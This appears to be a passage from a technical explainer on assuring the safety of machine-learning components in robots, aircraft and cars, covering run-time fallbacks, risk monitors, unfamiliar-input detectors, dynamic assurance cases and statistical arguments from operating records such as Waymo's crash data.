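This design is now an aviation standard. ASTM International published it as F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft containing functions too complex to certify in the usual way. Nagarajan and colleagues explain in their account of the standard's revision that engineers must check that every condition in which the complex function will operate has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the engineers must develop it or forbid operation in that condition. The monitor and the recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed.

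One aim of the revision was to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification while changing the certification as little as possible. One example in ASTM's 2021 edition is a machine-learning autopilot. In the version that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the autopilot keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over. The pilot can also disengage the autopilot.

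*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a 2020 demonstration that applied the 2017 standard to an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images and guided the steering. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line without using that network. One used satellite positioning, one used motion sensors, and one used conventional image processing to find the painted line. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The manager based this command on where the aircraft would come to rest as well as its current position, for the same reason that the cart has to switch before it reaches the lorry.

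The team deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team also generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software met them. A detector of unfamiliar input could help the aircraft resume after an intervention, but the safety monitors did not depend on it.

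*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the learned component. The demonstration supports this for the defects the team chose, which are realistic because an update trained on unbalanced data could easily have them. But Cofer presents individual runs, not a failure rate. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because satellite positioning can replace the camera. A robot that must find a hand among cardboard boxes may have no equally simple substitute for its camera.

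### Retraining after a switch

A fallback keeps the system safe when its controller performs poorly, but it does not improve that controller. Phan and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with the Neural Simplex Architecture. When the neural controller produces a potentially unsafe command, a verified controller takes over. The system then retrains the neural controller during operation and can later return control to it. In case studies with a rover crossing an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas, they reported that retraining made the neural controllers safer without much loss of performance.

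Each switch to the fallback is a useful training example because it shows where the controller went wrong. The system has to record the command the fallback overruled, not only what the machine did. Otherwise the controller learns from a history in which nothing went badly, and may keep producing the same command.

Because the safety proof does not depend on the learned controller, engineers can let the controller learn from its mistakes without risking a crash at every attempt, provided the proof's assumptions hold. Those assumptions sometimes fail, so a bad update can raise the risk even though the proof still applies. Suppose the old version needs the fallback on one trip in 1,000, and the brakes are weaker than assumed in one stop out of 10,000. If the two events are independent, they coincide on one trip in 10 million. If the new version needs the fallback on 50 trips in 1,000, they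 coincide on one trip in 200,000. Engineers should therefore compare how often each version triggers the fallback before they release an update.

### Keeping the safety argument up to date

In an assurance case, the claim that the cart stops before obstacles would depend on the switching formula, the brake tests, the motor's limit and the accuracy of the sensors. Retraining the driving network affects none of these, but fitting new tyres affects the brake tests.

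*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automatically updates part of an assurance case for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The software uses PRISM, which calculates the probability of events in a model of the robot. When the properties being checked or PRISM's results change, the software rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument. Engineers still have to link the results of a second verification tool by hand.

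For updates after deployment, the group proposes marking every claim as valid, invalid or uncertain, and using estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first. This would save a lot of work if the links between claims and evidence are complete. A missing link is dangerous because the software would leave a claim marked as valid after its evidence had expired. The group has implemented only the design stage, so the method has not been tested on a real update.

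### The price of a fallback

Allowing for the worst case makes a machine slower. If the cart's sensors reach only 10 metres ahead, the full formula limits it to about 7.4 metres per second, whereas it could travel at 8.6 with perfect sensors and no acceleration during the delay. The cart also often brakes when the learned controller would have stopped safely by itself. Better sensors and a faster monitor reduce both problems.

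Switching back to the learned controller creates another problem. As the cart slows, it needs less room to stop, so the monitor may classify it as safe again before it has stopped. If the learned controller then regains control and speeds up, the monitor soon has to brake again. Nagarajan and colleagues call this chattering and say designers must prevent it. One way is to require a larger distance for returning control than for taking it away.

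Designers can also add steps between normal operation and a full stop. In the taxiing demonstration, the command to slow down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) adds a second neural network for the same taxiing task. The two networks are accurate in different conditions, for example on different sides of the centre line. If the active network performs badly, the monitor checks whether the other can take over, and uses the conventional fallback only if it can't. This may preserve performance, but the monitor must correctly determine when each network is reliable, and an update to either network could make that assessment out of date.

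Stopping is not always safe. One requirement Cofer lists is to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying safely or end the flight somewhere harmless. In a later demonstration, Cofer used a conventional planner as the fallback for a neural one. Software predicted where each plan would take the aircraft and chose between them. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a harsher approach that the German Aerospace Center took for a cargo drone. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

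Even on the ground, the safest available action may protect one thing while putting another at risk. In an example from Abeywickrama and colleagues, a nuclear inspection robot halts when radiation exceeds the upper limit, then waits in the high-radiation area for someone to recover it.

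## Run-time monitors: estimating risk during operation

The monitor on the driverless cart compares one distance with one limit. But several changes, such as drizzle, a smeared lens and a busier road, can also add up to danger while each stays within its limit. Engineers can catch such combinations by having the machine recalculate its risk as it runs, using both the design-stage hazard analysis and current readings. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) at Vanderbilt University built an early system of this kind, *ReSonAte*, and tested it mainly on a simulated car.

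### From a diagram to an accident rate

ReSonAte uses a bow-tie diagram. Threats, which are ordinary events that can lead to danger, are on the left. The top event, which is the moment when the machine loses control of the hazard, is in the middle, and the consequences are on the right. Barriers, which are safeguards that can stop one event from leading to the next, lie on the lines between them.

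The car has two threats: a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in its path. The top event is approaching either of them too fast. The first barrier is the learned driving network, which should recognise the obstacle and slow down. The last is automatic emergency braking, which relies on radar. The accident rate is

(sum of each threat's rate × failure probability of its first barrier) × failure probability of the last barrier

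Suppose pedestrians cross once a minute and vehicles block the path twice a minute. The network fails to slow down for 10 per cent of the pedestrians and 5 per cent of the vehicles, and emergency braking fails 20 per cent of the time:

(1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.05) × 0.20 = 0.04 accidents a minute

If low sun then dazzles the cameras and the network fails 40 per cent of the time with both, the rate is six times as high:

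(1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.40) × 0.20 = 0.24 accidents a minute

The probability of at least one accident in the next t minutes is 1 − e^(−rate × t). Over one minute, this probability rises from 3.9 to 21.3 per cent. These accident rates are unrealistically high for a real car, but the same calculation works for lower rates.

In ReSonAte, the network's failure probability depends on readings from seven detectors. Each of the three cameras has one detector for blur and one for a blocked lens, and a seventh detector reports unfamiliar images. Emergency braking fails more often in heavy rain, which adds noise to the radar signal, and always fails if the radar breaks.

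To measure these effects for vehicles in the car's path, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulations in which that threat occurred once and everything else varied. For each yes-or-no reading, they counted the runs with that reading (n) and the failures among them (k), and estimated

failure probability = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If the left camera was blurred in 40 runs and the network failed in 9 of them, the estimate is 10 ÷ 42, or 24 per cent. With no failures, it would be 2.4 per cent rather than zero, because 40 successful runs cannot show that failure is impossible.

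Three hundred runs are too few to cover every combination of seven readings, so the group measured the effect of each reading separately and combined the results. For two readings that occur independently, the rule is

success with both = success with the first × success with the second ÷ overall success

If the network succeeds 90 per cent of the time overall, 80 per cent with a blurred left camera and 70 per cent with a blurred centre camera, the rule gives 62 per cent when both are blurred. But a network that can work with either camera alone may fail almost every time both are blurred. The rule avoids many simulations but is least reliable for combined faults, which are a main reason for recalculating risk.

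### When barriers fail together

Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose heavy rain, which falls 10 per cent of the time, impairs both the cameras and the radar:

| Weather | Share of time | First barrier fails | Last barrier fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Heavy rain | 10% | 55% | 65% | 35.75% |
| Average | | 10% | 20% | 4.25% |

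Multiplying the two averages gives 2 per cent, less than half the true figure. If the weather is known, the system can avoid this error by using the row for dry weather or the row for rain. ReSonAte does this when current conditions are known. When they are uncertain, its published formula averages the barriers on each side of the bow-tie before multiplying, which would give 2 per cent here.

Accounting for the weather does not correct for a shared cause that no sensor reports, such as mud across the front of the car. In the worst case, the brakes fail every time the network fails, and the accident rate in the first example is 0.2 a minute rather than 0.04. Engineers can reduce this error by measuring how often the last barrier fails when the first has already failed, as Hartsell and colleagues' procedure does, instead of testing the brakes on their own.

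### How well the estimates matched the collisions

The group tested the car in 46 simulated scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water, and added camera faults and bright light. Over about 600 runs, collisions were more frequent where the estimated rate was higher. The estimates also predicted collisions better than a fixed rate of 0.829 a minute, the average over all the runs. The log likelihood, a prediction score that is better closer to zero, was −709.8 for the changing estimates and −740.7 for the fixed rate. The comparison was demanding because nobody could have known the average beforehand. Above about one collision a minute, the estimates tended to be too high.

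Each risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its readings increased the time for one processing cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. If the controls have to wait for the monitors, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers an extra 1.9 metres before it responds.

These results are good evidence that the method can rank situations by danger, at least in the simulator that also supplied its probabilities. They are much weaker evidence about absolute risk on a real road. The test car crashed almost once a minute, whereas a production car crashes so rarely that 300 random runs would probably include no crash. The estimation rule would then give a failure probability of 1 in 302, however good the barrier was. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random runs would miss rare failures and suggest guided sampling. They assume that the system has correct information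 about the weather and other surroundings.

In a preliminary test on a simulated underwater vehicle, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25 when one thruster's efficiency fell to 60 per cent. The estimate fell to 0.15 after the control software responded by redistributing the work among the thrusters.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A vision network gives an answer for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data, so engineers often add a separate detector of unfamiliar input. Hartsell and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They trained it on 6,000 simulated images of clear and rainy scenes. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an image is. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring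 in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists several variants, including a network that learns to place familiar images close to a central point and measures how far from it a new image falls.

To set a threshold, engineers set aside some familiar images for calibration. For each new image, they calculate p, the share of calibration images that are at least as strange. If the alarm sounds whenever p is 1 per cent or less, about 1 per cent of familiar images will set it off. At 30 images a second, that is about 18 false alarms a minute.

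Combining evidence from several images can reduce this number. Hartsell and colleagues use a martingale, a running score that starts at 1. In one version, each image multiplies the score by 0.5 ÷ √p. An ordinary image with p = 0.5 lowers the score by about 30 per cent. An image with p = 0.01 multiplies it by five, so three of these in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If all the images are familiar and independent, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the machine runs.

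However, 20 ordinary images reduce the score to about 0.001, and the detector then needs eight strange images instead of three to reach 100. Engineers can restart the score regularly to keep the detector quick, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm. Consecutive video images are also not independent. One oddly painted lorry may appear in 60 of them, and each image raises the score as if it were new evidence.

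On the simulated car, the autoencoder-based detector scored an F1 of 98 per cent at recognising unusually bright scenes. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the detector finds. The simpler detectors for blur and blocked lenses scored 99 and 97 per cent. These results are less impressive than they look because the group created the faults itself. For example, the lens detector sounds an alarm when connected black pixels cover more than 15 per cent of the image, and the test faults covered 15 to 30 per cent. A greasy fingerprint might blur a pedestrian without producing any black pixels, and the lens detector would then miss it.

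A detector with a high F1 score in testing can also give many false alarms in operation. Suppose it catches 98 per cent of dangerous minutes and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of safe ones. If half the test minutes are dangerous, its F1 score is 98 per cent. In operation, perhaps one minute in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 minutes, the detector then gives 98 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms are correct. Its F1 score falls to 9 per cent because dangerous minutes are much rarer, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged.

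Realistic changes can be harder to detect than the sudden faults in these tests. A lens may get scratched over months, or a factory may gradually replace its light gloves with dark ones. If engineers regularly recalibrate the detector on recent images, each small change becomes part of its baseline, and it may never raise an alarm.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A new poster on the factory wall may cause an alarm although the network still finds every hand, and the network can miss a hand in a picture that looks ordinary. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates a monitor by how much it adds to safety and how much it reduces availability, and tests whether it intervenes only when a perception error is hazardous. Stopping the arm because of a poster would count against the monitor even if the detector correctly classified the image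 as new.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers can connect an alarm to safety more directly by monitoring the assumptions of a safety proof. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues list six such assumptions for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. These include that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts, and that its obstacle detector neither misses obstacles nor reports false ones.

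Some assumptions matter only at certain times. The position paper explains that missed obstacles can matter only while the vehicle is not detecting an obstacle, and false detections only while it is. But the printed formula reverses the two, so a monitor built from it would check for missed obstacles only when the vehicle had already detected one. A monitor's logic therefore needs as much review as the proof whose assumptions it checks.

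A monitor calculates a confidence between 0 and 1 for each assumption. Engineers calibrate the monitor on past data so that an assumption with a confidence of 0.8 holds about 80 per cent of the time. They then combine the confidences, most simply by multiplying them, so two assumptions with a confidence of 0.9 each give a combined confidence of 0.81.

Shared causes can make this product too cautious, but they can make the product of barrier failures dangerously low. If murky water breaks both assumptions at the same moments, both hold 90 per cent of the time rather than the estimated 81 per cent. For two redundant sensors that each fail 10 per cent of the time, multiplication predicts that both fail 1 per cent of the time. If murky water blinds both at the same moments, the true figure is 10 per cent.

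Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tested several ways to combine two monitors. They used 194 simulated runs of an underwater vehicle, with a 33 per cent chance that a fin would jam, and mountain car, a standard toy problem in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. They scored monitors by how often a randomly chosen safe case received higher confidence than an unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For the underwater vehicle, the monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66 separately, and their product scored 0.82. For the car, the scores were 0.70 and 0.67 separately and 0.78 combined. A method that also used data on how the two monitors behave together scored 0.92 for the underwater vehicle.

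The assumptions were well chosen, since when they failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6 per cent of the time and the car only 18 per cent. The calibration was less dependable. A more cautious setting removed the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car, because one of the car's monitors became more overconfident when its confidence was already above 90 per cent. The group suggests using such monitors as an early warning and not to make the final decision about safety.

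### Linking uncertainty to harm

A monitor can also predict how badly a component will perform in the current conditions. *MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on a rover for construction sites. A second neural network, the behaviour oracle, receives the same camera image as the rover's object detector and predicts how many more objects the detector will miss than in clear conditions. A loss of less than 5 per cent counts as little impact, 5 to 10 per cent as degraded, and more than 10 per cent as compromised.

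A goal model, which is a tree of requirements with a measurable test for each, connects these categories to actions. In one scenario, a dump truck raises a cloud of dust. The oracle rates the detector as degraded, and the rover slows and keeps further from objects until the dust settles. If lens flare compromises the detector, the rover stops. This approach is more useful than an alarm for any unusual image, because dust that does not affect detection does not interrupt the rover. However, the group trained the oracle on simulated rain, dust and lens flare, so its predictions are less trustworthy for other problems. The demonstration also consists of individual scenarios, which do not show how often the oracle is wrong.

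To link uncertainty to causes of harm, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance turn the fault tree for their self-parking car into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. During operation, sensors supply the current rain, light and speed, and the network calculates how much confidence to place in the object detector. The network also accounts for the detector's own uncertainty, which the pair estimate by running the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and comparing the answers. Experts set the initial probabilities, and simulation records can improve them. The pair showed the method running in a driving simulator but did not measure whether low confidence preceded failures.

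Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, replace expert guesses with field data, kept separately for each situation. Suppose a detector misses 2 of 1,000 people in dry weather and nobody has tested it in heavy rain. The overall miss rate of 0.2 per cent hides this gap. The method therefore also calculates

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (number of observations + 2)

The calculation gives an uncertainty of 0.002 for dry weather and 1 for rain, where 1 means complete uncertainty. If the detector misses a person while the system is 70 per cent sure it is raining, 0.7 of the miss counts towards rain and 0.3 towards dry weather. The calculation combines the results into one estimate, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. Engineers can collect the data in shadow mode, in which the detector runs but does not control the vehicle, but they still need another source to tell when it has missed someone.

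Other recent methods try to predict violations. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a model of how the system moves between hidden states that gives each probability as a range instead of a single value. If the chance of a violation in each step is between 1 and 3 per cent, the risk over ten steps is between about 10 and 26 per cent, and a cautious monitor acts on the higher figure. In their tests, these monitors did particularly well against monitors that use collected data without a model of the system.

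The more often a monitor checks, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a monitor that checks ten times a second has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within ten seconds. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this problem for a learned safety certificate, a function that helps show whether the system will stay safe. The monitor tests whether the certificate still fits the system's behaviour, with a limit on false alarms that holds even under continuous checking. An alarm can trigger an intervention and then an update of both the certificate and the controller. One intended use is a warehouse drone that was trained in simulation and flies through a building whose layout keeps changing.

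### Which claim a reading can withdraw

A risk estimate is useful only if somebody has decided what should happen when it rises. In a dynamic assurance case, engineers link monitors to individual claims in the safety argument. A bad reading then withdraws the claim it contradicts and leaves unrelated claims in place. For the sorting robot, the links might look like this:

| Reading | Claim it withdraws | Action |
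|---|---|---|
| Light falls below 100 lux | The network detects hands in the current light | Stop the arm until the light returns |
| Images arrive 0.2 seconds late | The arm starts braking within 0.1 seconds | Increase the protective distance from 1.09 to 1.61 metres |
| The arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop | The arm stops within 0.3 seconds | Stop work and inspect the brakes |
| Images stay unfamiliar for several seconds | Earlier vision tests apply to this scene | Slow the arm and save the images for an engineer |

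If the images arrive late, the brake test results are still valid, so the robot can keep working with a larger distance. A single score for the whole robot would not show which of these actions to take. Hartsell and colleagues use a simpler rule. If the estimated risk of a hazard exceeds a set limit, the claim about that hazard no longer holds, and the car stops or the underwater vehicle surfaces. A system could also switch to a verified controller.

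*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitor, the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the alarm. An accurate monitor can still be too slow to meet the response deadline. The example workcell with 1.3 metres of clear view can tolerate about 0.08 seconds of extra delay. A detector that needs three strange images at 30 images a second takes 0.1 seconds, too late to protect a hand already moving towards the arm, but it can still slow the arm before the next person arrives.

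Some evidence should lower confidence in a claim but not lead to its immediate withdrawal. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) studied this with a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66 per cent. In operation, a monitor measures the share of nearby cones the detector misses in each image and counts the image as a violation if that share is above a limit.

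If new results were simply added to the old ones, ten more misses in a row would lower the success rate only to 95.3 per cent, even if fog had just made every cone invisible to the detector. The group therefore uses a rule that lowers confidence in the linked claim immediately after a violation and raises it gradually after good results. This makes the safety argument respond faster, but the confidence value is no longer an ordinary estimate of how often the detector succeeds. The demonstration also used a simulator that supplies the true positions of the cones. A car on the road would need another way to find them.

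Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a fixed confidence threshold for each claim, such as 0.95, below which the software reopens the claim for review. This suits evidence that engineers can examine later, but a robot beside a worker also needs an automatic response. Some companies already combine readings from the whole vehicle. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites the robotaxi company Zoox's "robot monitor", which assesses a vehicle's overall health across hardware and software. Companies can also collect such indicators across a fleet to reveal patterns that data from one vehicle would not show.

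### What an update does to a monitor

A monitor calibrated on one version of a component can misestimate the risk after the component is updated. In the bow-tie example, the old network failed with 10 per cent of pedestrians and 5 per cent of vehicles. If both rates increase to 40 per cent after an update, the true accident rate rises to 0.24 a minute, but the system still calculates 0.04 from the old failure probabilities. If the update instead halves the failures, the system overestimates the risk and may stop the car unnecessarily.

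An update to the driving network affects detectors of unfamiliar input in different ways. An autoencoder that uses only camera images gives the same scores as before, but they may no longer reflect what the network can handle. If the network has learned from night images, the autoencoder may still sound an alarm every evening although the network can now drive in the dark. A detector that uses signals from inside the network may produce different scores for the same images. Suppose 1 per cent of familiar images exceeded its threshold before the update and 5 per cent do afterwards. At 30 images a second, false alarms on single images then rise from 18 to 90 a minute. If the scores fall instead, the detector may miss unfamiliar images, and engineers could easily mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

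MoDALAS has a similar weakness because its oracle learned how dust and rain affected one particular object detector. When that detector changes, engineers need to measure the effects again and probably retrain the oracle. Ruchkin and colleagues' simple product is easier to maintain because engineers can recalibrate only the changed component's monitor. The more accurate method for the underwater vehicle needs new data on how all the monitors behave together.

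Engineers should therefore test and release a component and its monitors together. They can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and in closed-loop tests, count false and missed alarms for each, and set new thresholds before deploying the update. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' plan for assurance after an update, engineers also restore or adjust the monitors' thresholds once they have new evidence.

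Online learning leaves no time for this recalibration. A monitor calibrated on the errors of CORAL's classifier would have needed new data after each of the classifier's 19 changes in the two-hour session. Monitors of light, distance and stopping time avoid this problem if their sensors don't depend on the classifier, but they can't detect that the classifier has learned to put red objects in the wrong box.

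## Operating records: how much experience supports a safety claim

Operating records show what happened to real machines over months or years, whereas run-time monitors estimate the risk at a single moment. Because the records come from real use, they don't depend on how well a simulator imitates a camera. But serious harm is rare, so a fleet has to run for a very long time before a clean record is strong evidence of safety, and engineers have usually changed the software by then.

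### Three divided by n

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and the miles are independent. The probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5 per cent when np = ln 20, or about 3. A clean record of n miles therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the bound

p < 3 ÷ n

To support a bound of one death per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles, and if two occur, to 630 million.

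A confidence of 95 per cent means that a car worse than the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the car has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, because that chance would also depend on what the engineers knew beforehand.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. They used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that they match it. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

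This argument predates self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli made it for life-critical software in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Some flight-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the same rule, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recounts the 1990s conclusion that confidence at this level has to come partly from other evidence.

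The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure, that past miles resemble future ones, and that the car stays the same. Independence is doubtful too, because a long clean run may only reflect a stretch of easy conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the confidence that an assessor who is unsure of independence could justify in the worst case. It rose at first as the clean record grew, but eventually fell.

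### Adding what the engineers already know

Engineers usually have some evidence of a system's safety before it operates, such as a proof that a fallback works or the results of thousands of simulations. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with operating data, but it normally requires a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, which few experts can justify. With conservative Bayesian inference, experts specify only the constraints on the distribution that they can justify, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with those constraints.

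Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give a simple example. An expert is 99 per cent confident that a safety system fails in fewer than 0.0005 of the demands on it, and can say nothing about the remaining 1 per cent. In the worst case, the system fails at exactly 0.0005 if the expert is right and always fails if the expert is wrong:

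0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

This is 21 times the expert's original figure. The system then handles 50 demands without a failure, so it does not fail every time. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about 2 per cent of the time, which is bad enough to matter but still has a 36 per cent chance of passing 50 demands. Repeating the calculation with this possibility gives 0.000573, close to the original figure of 0.0005. More successes bring the result closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the expert gave no reason to expect anything better.

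*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to cars. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case, the other 10 per cent is the probability that the car is only slightly less safe than a human driver. The table shows how 69 million miles without a death would change these beliefs.

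| Possibility | Belief beforehand | Chance of a clean record | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times safer than a human | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.893 |
| Just worse than a human | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.047 |

The first product is 95 per cent of the total, so 69 million miles are enough, compared with 275 million by the RAND method. But if the engineers start with only 10 per cent confidence, they need 476 million miles. The saving comes entirely from the initial 90 per cent confidence, which the engineers have to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems that are simple enough to verify and do not use machine learning.

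Conservative Bayesian inference also requires more miles than the RAND method after failures. To show that a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, even with the 90 per cent starting confidence, compared with about 5 billion for the RAND method.

### What an update does to the count

All of these calculations are for a car that stays the same. When engineers install a new version, they have to decide how much of the old record still counts.

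The strictest approach is to restart the record from zero after each update. This assumes nothing about the update, but it makes claims about rare events almost impossible to support. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets a new release every four weeks, each version drives 20 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles support only an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the US rate. Restarting is unworkable for online learning, because the system changes too often. CORAL's classifier changed about once every 14 actions, and 14 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 20 per cent.

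Engineers could instead carry over the whole record, which assumes the new version is certainly no worse. This is reasonable for a change to the seat heating but hard to defend for a retrained vision network, which may be better on average and worse at dusk. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could be defensible if a fixed safety subsystem catches most of the learned component's mistakes, because the car's overall failure rate may then stay roughly constant through many updates. They call this a first approximation, because a changed component makes different mistakes and the subsystem may be worse at catching them.

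The third option is to carry over part of the record, with a stated level of confidence that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for an old version with 69 million miles and no deaths. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the new version is at least as safe as a human, it would need this many miles of its own without a death:

| Treatment of the old record | Further miles needed |
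|---|---|
| Start again, with the RAND method | 275 million |
| Start again, 90% confident that the new version is 100 times safer than a human | 69 million |
| Carry over, certain that the new version is no worse | 0 |
| Carry over, 99% confident | about 19 million |
| Carry over, 80% confident | about 170 million |

A doubt of only 1 per cent adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80 per cent confidence, using the old record seems worse than discarding it, since starting again could take only 69 million miles. This is because the two calculations start from different knowledge. Starting again with 69 million miles requires 90 per cent confidence in the new version itself. Someone who has only 80 per cent confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one must allow, in the worst case, for a 20 per cent chance that the car is dangerous.

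The argument that an updated version is no worse than the old one therefore needs to be very strong. Closed-loop tests of both versions can support it, as can comparing how often each triggers the fallback. A company's history of updates could also help, but by the rule of three it would take about 300 updates without a harmful one to show that fewer than 1 per cent are harmful. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem for software in general. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the reasoning to other claims of this type, such as that a system is "proven in use". The reasoning also applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city with different roads.

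A company can limit the harm from a wrong judgement by releasing the new version gradually. Bishop and other researchers call this confidence bootstrapping. Suppose a new version drives 1 million miles in a few cars without seriously injuring anyone. The rule of three puts its rate below 3 serious injuries per million miles, so the next 100,000 miles should bring no more than 0.3 serious injuries on average. After 10 million miles without a serious injury, the company can allow another million with the same limit on expected injuries. The company still takes a chance on the early miles, but few people are exposed to that risk.

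### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driving without a human driver. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. In the table, the totals for serious injuries, all injuries and airbag deployments are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals account only for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes.

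| Crashes | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 88 | 169 | 48% (36–58%) |

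Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark. Waymo's rate of these collisions is half the benchmark rate, but its rates for other crash types are much further below the benchmark, so rear-end collisions make up a larger share. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) makes this point about Waymo's earlier studies, in which Kusano and colleagues found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles and, over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction at intersections.

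Waymo employees carried out these studies, but the work was peer reviewed and other researchers can download the data. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. It covers the roughly 50 million miles that Waymo's cars travelled without a driver from July 2021 to December 2024. In that period they had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

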